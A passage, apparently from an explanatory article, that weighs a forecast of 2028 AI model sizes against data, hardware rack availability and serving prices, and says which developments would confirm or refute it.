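The data assumption is even harder to check, since developers don't disclose how much text, code, images and video they have collected. More data would make the model better, smaller and cheaper to serve. Nesov bases the even split between repetition and extra parameters on a loose reading of one study. He takes the ratio of tokens to parameters from Meta's work on Llama 3, which used a training budget about 500 times smaller than the one he assumes for 2028.

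Nesov means the forecast as a rough minimum, because he sees little reason for a developer to leave the memory empty once it has solved the engineering problems. A leading model of late 2028 with 50 trillion parameters would therefore count against the forecast, but one with 400 trillion would not. Checking this would require developers to disclose the sizes of their models. Nesov also allows that a new algorithm could change the outlook at any time, so a miss would not necessarily refute his reasoning.

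The dates and prices are easier to test. If Kyber racks are running in large numbers in 2027, SemiAnalysis was wrong and the 2028 limit rises again. If a company sells a model of more than 100 trillion parameters at ordinary speeds on existing racks, Nesov has overestimated how much the scale-up system matters. DeepSeek's practice of spreading experts over many servers already suggests this for smaller models. The first check comes in 2027, when Rubin racks should be plentiful. By Nesov's reasoning, flagship models would then be about three times the size of his 2026 model, and at his rate for Rubin, each input token would cost about 1.6 times as much to serve. If prices fall and replies get faster that year, and no new, more expensive tier appears, that would suggest developers had found a better use for the chips than larger models.
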